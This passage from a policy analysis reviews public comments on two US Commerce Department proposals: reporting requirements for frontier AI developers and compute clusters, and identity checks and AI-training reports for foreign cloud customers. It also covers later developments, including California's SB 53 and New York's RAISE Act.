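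A compute threshold also works better for some purposes than others. It is a reasonable way to find the developers spending the most on new models, who are likely to discover new abilities first. It will miss some models with dangerous abilities, because others can later reproduce those abilities with less compute. Lowering the threshold every eight months to account for this would soon cover many more companies, including some with little to report.

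Encode Justice wanted BIS to revise the thresholds twice a year. It also found a flaw in the separate, lower threshold for models trained "primarily" on biological data. Suppose one model is trained on 100 units of data, 60 of them biological, and another on 200 units, 80 of them biological. The second has learned from more biological data but may escape the lower threshold because that data makes up only 40 percent of its total. Encode Justice suggested setting either a clear percentage or a limit on the total amount of biological data, and conceded that each would have drawbacks.

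SIIA and CCIA did not object to using compute but wanted everyone to calculate it the same way. Both recommended principles that Frontier Model Forum companies had agreed on after BIS's January 2024 survey.

### Keeping the answers secret

BIS acknowledged that it would collect extremely sensitive information and asked how to store it. Anyone who broke into its files might find the locations of model weights, the weak points in companies' security and the results of weapons-related tests, all in one place.

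The rule had companies send their notices to an ordinary email address. SIIA objected to encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email, because anyone who broke into the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure website like the one the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses to collect statements from software suppliers. METR proposed that BIS publish an encryption key so that companies could encrypt messages that only BIS could read. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform.

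The Chamber and CCIA also wanted the reports to be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request federal records, and SIIA wanted BIS to say whether they would be exempt. BIS had already said it would treat all the answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, so the exemption would mostly have made an existing protection explicit. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation cited the danger to companies' proprietary information as one reason for BIS to withdraw the rule.

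MIRI proposed three levels of protection for reported information so that secrecy would not become an excuse for reporting less. The strictest would cover technical secrets that would let others build powerful models, the locations of model weights, and cybersecurity details. BIS could share test results for dangerous capabilities with bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute, and general information would need little protection. IAPS went further and suggested that BIS might become a clearinghouse, sorting safety reports and passing them to whoever needed them. Sharing reports more widely would help warnings reach the agencies that could act on them, but each additional recipient would increase the risk of a leak.

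### Checking what companies report

Under the proposed rule, BIS would have depended mainly on what companies chose to tell it. Several groups wanted other sources.

Chaudhry recommended a confidential channel for employees, who are likely to notice a dangerous ability first and may fear punishment for reporting it. Their employer might also describe test results more favorably than they would. IAPS wanted a similar channel that outsiders could also use. Palisade Research wanted companies to confirm that their nondisclosure agreements did not prevent employees from using such a channel, and proposed that BIS interview employees from several teams every quarter. An anonymous channel would have been the easiest of these measures for BIS to add, since it had already planned an email address for the reports. Protecting employees from retaliation would have been harder, but Palisade Research thought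 the channel would be valuable even without that protection.

Chaudhry also wanted BIS to get the raw data from red-teaming, including unusual results that companies might discard, and anonymous profiles of the testers. An average can hide an important result. If 19 of 20 testers get nothing useful from a model and one gets a workable plan for a biological attack, the success rate is only 5 percent. BIS could use the profiles to see whether the other 19 had known what to ask. Reporting raw data would also increase the volume of material and the harm from a leak, both already concerns for industry. Chaudhry would have accepted the range and distribution of the results from companies that could not share the raw data.

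The Future of Life Institute's most ambitious proposal was a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Chipmakers would report large sales, data centers would report the number and type of their chips, and developers would report which hardware they used. BIS could then compare the three sets of reports and question, for example, a company that had bought 60,000 chips but reported no cluster. Chaudhry wanted later standards to use features of the chips themselves, such as a way to confirm a chip's general location.

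A registry would make it harder for owners to avoid reporting by splitting a cluster into parts just below the threshold. To address the same evasion, MIRI suggested that cloud companies report some customers who used less computing power than the threshold. But a registry would cover many owners who never train a large model, far more than the zero to 15 companies BIS expected to hear from.

### What became of the rule

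The rule was still on BIS's spring 2025 agenda after Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (September 2025) lists it among the rules at the "final rule stage". The agenda also included an entry for rescinding another Biden-era AI rule, on exports of advanced chips, but none for rescinding this one.

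An agenda only lists plans, and an old entry may remain because nobody has removed it. The Commerce section of the federal government's *Regulatory Reform Report* on actions completed in fiscal year 2025, which ended on September 30, does not include the reporting rule, so BIS had probably neither finished the rule nor formally withdrawn it by then. Companies had no duty to send the quarterly notices while the rule remained a proposal.

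In September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can only estimate how many models and companies have exceeded the threshold since, whereas the rule would have given BIS the companies' own figures.

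### State laws on the same questions

California kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, a frontier AI law enacted in September 2025. The law counts the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning and similar changes toward the total, which settles the question BIS had left open. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addresses SIIA's worry about start-ups more directly than a compute threshold can.

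As enacted, SB 53 requires both regular and prompt reports, much as MIRI and others had wanted BIS to require. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also let employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Its duties are due to begin in January 2027.

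Neither law requires a developer to tell the government about a training run before it starts, or a cluster owner to report where its chips are. California's SB 53 does require developers to publish their safety policies, whereas BIS would have kept nearly everything it collected confidential. The public can therefore learn more from SB 53 than it would have from the BIS rule, but a government planning for the next generation of models would learn less.

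## Whether cloud providers should identify foreign customers and report their AI training

BIS's proposed cloud rule of January 29, 2024 would require US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities and report some of those customers' AI training. It addressed foreign developers who rent American servers, while BIS's later reporting rule covered AI developers and cluster owners in the United States. Most of the cloud industry and several privacy groups objected to the cloud rule.

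The identity checks came from Trump's Executive Order 13984 of 2021, and the training reports from Biden's AI order. Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions with a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency. President Obama declared one in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

### From the 2021 notice to the 2024 proposal

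The Department of Commerce first asked about identity checks on September 24, 2021, in an advance notice, a set of questions that comes before a proposed rule. Among other things, it asked whether providers could check foreign customers without in practice checking everyone, a question that became one of the main disputes in 2024.

The Commerce Department received 21 comments on the notice. In its summary, it reported general support for verifying all prospective customers, though some commenters expected attackers to get around any checks. Many commenters wanted the police to regain access to data about the owners of internet domain names, which had become harder to get under the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

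The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centers and other internet companies, describes some of the earlier comments. The Motion Picture Association read the order's definition of IaaS broadly enough to include domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. ITI and Microsoft described how providers already looked for abuse, for example by comparing an account's activity with its past behavior.

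Interest was much greater in 2024, by which time Commerce had turned most of its questions into specific requirements. *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024) reports that BIS received nearly 500 comments, including one in which Amazon Web Services raised security concerns about the requirements.

| Subject | Advance notice, 2021 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
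|---|---|---|
| AI training | Not mentioned | Providers report large training runs by foreign customers |
| Method of checking | Should Commerce combine fixed minimums with each provider's own judgment of risk? | Yes |
| Resellers | How hard would it be to track customers through them? | Foreign resellers must run their own checks |
| Foreign subsidiaries of US providers | Should the rule cover them? | They do not count as US providers |
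| Keeping records | Should there be a time limit? | At least two years after the account closes or someone last uses it |
| Exemptions | Which security practices should qualify? | A program to deter abuse, which Commerce must approve |

Commerce also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, because commenters had persuaded it that verifying them would be too burdensome.

### One customer, from sign-up to training run

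Suppose a robotics company in Brazil rents chips from a reseller in Portugal, which gets them from a US cloud provider. Commerce has little direct power over the reseller, so its proposal would require the US provider to work only with foreign resellers that have a written Customer Identification Program, meaning procedures for finding out who their customers are.

Before opening the account, the reseller would need the Brazilian company's name, address, country of incorporation, payment details, email address and telephone number, and the places from which it would use the servers. The reseller would also have to record the IP addresses from which the company managed its account, and the date and time of each visit.

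The reseller would then have to identify the company's beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control at least 25 percent of it or who exercise "substantial control". If the founder owns 55 percent, an investor 30 percent and the employees the rest, the founder and the investor count. A hired chief executive with no shares probably counts too, because the job gives them control. But if five partners owned 20 percent each, the reseller might not have to identify any of them unless one had substantial control.

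The reseller could verify these people's identities with documents, other methods or both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who they were. It would have to explain in its program when it would refuse, restrict or close an account because it could not verify someone's identity. It would keep the identifying details, a copy or description of each document, and a note of how it resolved any discrepancies.

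The US provider would receive the reseller's procedures and some annual figures, but would not routinely receive its customer files. If Commerce asked for the reseller's written program, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If the provider learned that the reseller was not following the program, it would have to start closing the reseller's account, and end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem.

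Suppose that on March 1 the Brazilian company signs an agreement to train a model that meets Commerce's conditions for a report. The reseller has 15 days, until March 16, to report this to the US provider, which has until March 31 to report it to Commerce. The report identifies the company and its owners, estimates the number of operations, and gives the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It also describes any breaches in the past four years that exposed weights or source code, and how the company protects the model's weights. Commerce could ask for more information, and the provider would have 15 days to answer.

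These deadlines conflict if the reseller finds out late. If it learns on April 20 that the March agreement was for a large training run, it has until May 5 to tell the provider, but the provider's deadline passed on March 31. Commerce could have fixed this by counting the provider's 30 days from the day the reseller found out.

### Exemptions and bans

Commerce could exempt a provider, a particular reseller or a type of account from the identity checks if the provider or reseller had a good enough program for deterring abuse. The program would have to define warning signs ("red flags"), look for them and respond to them, for example by suspending an account. Commerce would also consider whether the company cooperated with the police and shared methods with other providers through a consortium. The Institute for Security and Technology began a study of how these programs and the consortium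 might work.

CCIA (2024) preferred abuse programs to identity checks but doubted that companies could rely on the exemption from those checks. Commerce set no deadline for deciding on applications, offered no appeal, and could revoke an exemption at any time. The exemption also would not cover the training reports. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that one of the red flags was suspicious identity documents, which a provider would see only if it already collected them. A company would therefore have good reason to choose the identity checks over spending heavily on a new abuse program, even if it thought the checks were less effective.

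Commerce could ban or restrict the Brazilian company's account if it found the company had a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. It could also impose conditions on everyone in Brazil if a significant number of people there obtained or resold US cloud services for that purpose, so the company might lose its servers because of what others had done. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A ban would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it.

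Training a large model would not in itself be grounds for a ban. After assessing a provider's compliance, Commerce could recommend precautions or review a transaction under its separate rules on technology supply chains.

The proposal was also inconsistent about when a ban would start. Commerce wrote in its explanation that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the text of the regulation, the ban would start as soon as the Secretary decides, yet providers would not have to act for 180 days. Six months would be a long time to leave a known attacker on a rented server, although a provider could choose to close the account sooner.

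### The case for knowing who rents a server

Attackers can rent a server, use it to steal data or break into another network, and switch to another server before investigators trace them. The Department of Commerce was particularly worried about foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. Police could then be unable to get a customer's name even with a valid legal demand, and the government would find it harder to identify and warn victims.

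One stated purpose of the rule was to help the police obtain records, so the rule could help with investigating attacks as well as preventing them. Someone with a stolen passport might pass the identity check but still leave payment details and login times that later helped investigators.

But Commerce had little evidence about the size of the problem. It acknowledged that it could not calculate the number of attacks or the dollar value of the rule's benefits.

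Supporters of identity checks can also argue that the checks would make export controls more effective. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but those restrictions are much less effective if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in another country. Under the proposed rule, the Portuguese reseller might discover that the Brazilian company's main investor was Chinese, and the US government could learn that the Brazilian company was training a very large model.

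Commerce did not rely on this argument in its proposal, which was about cyberattacks. The rule would also have closed only part of the gap. It would have revealed some rentals without forbidding them, and a Malaysian company that bought American chips for its own data center would have had no duties under the rule unless it also resold a US provider's services.

CSET (2024) supported the identity checks but was less sure about the training reports. It wanted BIS to explain more clearly why the agency needed to monitor AI model development and what threat it had in mind. CSET recommended going ahead with only the identity checks until then. It also wanted allied governments to adopt similar rules, which would leave customers with fewer places to go to avoid them.

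### Cost and lost customers

The Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. It counted 25 providers for the low figure and added 1,812 telecommunications resellers for the high one, though most of those resellers probably did not sell cloud services.

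The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought Commerce had counted the wrong industry. It pointed to the Census category for computing infrastructure and web hosting, which has more than 17,000 companies. Commerce's high cost estimate averages about $93,000 a year for each of the 1,837 companies it counted. At that rate, 17,000 companies would pay about $1.6 billion a year, but the true total would be lower because the category includes companies that do not rent out servers.

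Commerce and the coalition also disagreed about the cost of one check. Commerce assumed 20 minutes of work, or $39 by the coalition's account. The coalition cited a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. But banks also have to look for money laundering, so their costs are a poor guide to the cost of confirming who is renting a server. One coalition member gave a better indication, estimating that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Resellers could avoid designing a program by agreeing to adopt their supplier's, but they would still have to run it.

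CCIA warned that providers would stop offering some free services that small businesses and civil society groups use, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. A provider might not want to spend money verifying customers who pay nothing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called identity checks costly and ineffective at scale, and wanted the government to revise or rescind Trump's 2021 order.

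Foreign customers could avoid the checks by switching to a provider outside the United States. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition expected business customers to be especially likely to leave because they would have to disclose who owned them. These departures would hurt security as well as revenue, since attackers could leave too, and US investigators might get less help from a foreign provider. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shares Commerce's goal but doubts that its methods would work (*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, 2024).

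German and Japanese industry bodies joined ITI, SIIA and other US groups in a letter that CCIA (2024) published. They suggested limiting the training reports to customers from "countries of concern" to avoid damaging relations with allies. This would spare most foreign customers, but it would work only if Commerce considered ownership as well as location. Otherwise, a company from one of those countries could escape reporting by using a subsidiary in another country, such as Brazil.

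### Which services and models the rule covers

Commerce defined IaaS as a service that provides computing resources on which customers can run software "that is not predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that this could include blogging platforms and online photo storage. That reading is unconvincing, because Commerce also wrote that the customer typically controls the operating system, storage and applications, and bloggers do not control these.

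The coalition had a better argument about content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, and proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic. Commerce specifically included both because it wanted to cover services that attackers use. But customers of these services generally cannot install their own software, so some of the services did not fit Commerce's definition.

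Commerce was even less clear about which AI models providers would have to report. The definition covered any model that could "aid or automate aspects of" malicious cyber activity, which here included tricking people and spreading disinformation. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) pointed out that almost any model that generates text or images could do this. Commerce planned to publish technical conditions later, possibly including an amount of training compute, but commenters had to respond without seeing them.

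Commerce called these future conditions "interpretive rules", which agencies can issue without asking for comments. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that an interpretive rule can only explain an existing duty, whereas these conditions would determine who had to report. Commerce's description of the conditions as "binding" supports this objection.

BSA proposed requiring reports only above a defined amount of compute, such as the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. This would also help with the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's complaint that its member providers had no means of monitoring customers' work and would not know whether someone was training a model, let alone a dangerous one.

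A provider knows how many chips it has rented out and for how long. If a customer rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days, the chips can perform at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, even at their full 8-bit speed. That is a twentieth of BSA's threshold, so the provider could tell that no report was needed without looking at the customer's work. For a customer with 50,000 chips, the provider would still have to find out whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on the customer's word. That would be reasonable for most customers, but those with something to hide would be the most likely to lie.

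Providers would have to report only what they knew or had strong reason to suspect, and could not deliberately avoid finding out. Commerce did not directly require them to inspect customers' work, but they would have to describe every year the tools they used to detect large training runs, so a provider with no such tools would have to disclose that.

### The case against collecting identities

Providers can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. Under the proposal, they would have to make reasonable efforts to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a "U.S. person". CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition concluded that providers would collect personal information from every customer.

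CDT thought identifying foreign customers would mean demanding passports, green cards or possibly birth certificates, since foreigners can get U.S. driver's licenses. But it overlooked that Commerce counted anyone located in the United States as a U.S. person, so a French student in Chicago would qualify without being a citizen or permanent resident. Proof of location might have been enough for most people, but an American living abroad would still have needed something like a passport.

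CDT was concerned about journalists, dissidents and other people who could be in danger if their records leaked. It wanted Commerce to specify which documents providers could accept and to make providers destroy them promptly after confirming that someone was a U.S. person. Foreign customers would face a greater risk because providers would have to keep their details for at least two years. The records would also attract hackers, even though the rule was meant to prevent cyberattacks.

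CDT and CCIA expected a conflict with the GDPR, which requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and often to delete what they no longer use. Commerce had considered this after the 2021 comments and replied that either the law did not protect the information or an exemption applied, but it did not say which exemption. A company such as the Portuguese reseller would have had to rely on that answer and risk breaking European law.

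CCIA also warned that other governments might copy the rule, or demand the records that resellers in their countries had collected. A government could use those records to find out who was behind a website that criticized it. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) raises similar concerns about collecting and disclosing users' information.

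CDT suggested keeping less data for less time, which would have reduced these risks while keeping the checks. For example, a provider could record that it had seen a valid passport and delete the image. Commerce already allowed providers to keep a description of a document instead of a copy, but those that feared an audit would probably have kept the copy.

### Whether Commerce had the authority

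CDT's main legal objection was to the training reports. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer storage or computing to the public from giving the government customers' names, addresses and payment details without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Commerce wanted providers to send these details automatically. CDT argued that the general wording of the emergency powers law could not override such a specific prohibition, and cited an article by a former top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies and a former Google security director that made the same argument.

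The Act has exceptions, including one for customers who consent. CDT said none applied, but did not explain why providers could not ask for consent when someone opened an account. A court might doubt that such consent was voluntary if the government required it. Commerce had not addressed the Act in its proposal, so the Act was probably the most serious legal problem for the reports. It did not affect the identity checks, which CDT opposed only on privacy grounds.

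CCIA and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition challenged the identity checks too. They argued that the emergency powers law covers only transactions with a foreign interest, so Commerce could not regulate an American company's dealings with an American customer. Commerce could answer that providers had to ask every customer some questions to find out which ones were foreign.

The two groups also noted that Congress had barred presidents from using this law to regulate the flow of "information or informational materials" across borders. That objection is stronger for content delivery networks, which transmit content, than for rented servers.

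### What would show whether identity checks work

The critics' best source on whether identity checks would work was a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, the committee concluded that the checks were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign attackers and recommended developing best practices first. The committee expected a larger market in stolen identities and noted that attackers could take over other people's servers or move to providers abroad. CCIA cited Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hid behind routers and security cameras it had hijacked.

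The committee also said it had not been briefed on any rigorous studies of the options. That undermines its prediction as well as Commerce's, because without studies nobody knew how many attackers a check would stop.

Investigators could start by examining a sample of servers that attackers had used. Suppose that of 1,000 such servers, attackers had hijacked 400 from legitimate customers and rented 250 with stolen identities good enough to pass an identity check. Checks could have kept attackers from using at most the other 350. If the attackers who used 200 of those would have moved to a foreign provider instead, checks could have prevented attacks from at most 150.

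Commerce could learn more by introducing the checks in stages. It had planned to give providers about a year to comply, so it could have chosen at random which ones started first and compared rates of confirmed abuse between those that had started and those that had not. It would also need to track foreign providers to see whether attackers had quit or moved to them. The exemptions would complicate the comparison, because the providers with the best security would be the most likely to be exempted and leave the study.

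The annual figures that Commerce planned to collect would not have shown whether identity checks help investigations. They would have included the number of customers a provider failed to verify, but that count would not have separated honest people who lacked the right documents from criminals who gave up. To judge the benefit, Commerce would need to know how often providers' records led the police to a suspect before and after the checks began.

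The training reports would need a separate test. AI companies could tell researchers about some of their past training runs, and cloud providers could try to identify those runs from billing and power data alone. The results would show how many large runs providers miss and how often they mistake other work for training.

### After the revocation

In March 2025, a database of AI policies still listed the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as a proposal. Commerce has apparently not issued a final version since, so the rule does not require providers to identify customers or report training runs.

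Because Trump's 2021 order remains in force, Commerce could finish the identity-check requirement without a new order. It would need another legal basis to require the training reports, and it would also have to answer CDT's objection.

The government has since used export controls to address chip rental. In May 2025, BIS warned that companies might need a license to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if they knew the provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers in support of weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This covers some of the most dangerous uses but not ordinary commercial training.

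In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let Commerce control remote access to restricted technology, including AI chips, much as it controls hardware exports. Commerce could then require a license for some rentals, which the 2024 proposal would not have done. To comply, providers would have to know who their customers were and who owned them, so they would need many of the identity checks in that proposal.
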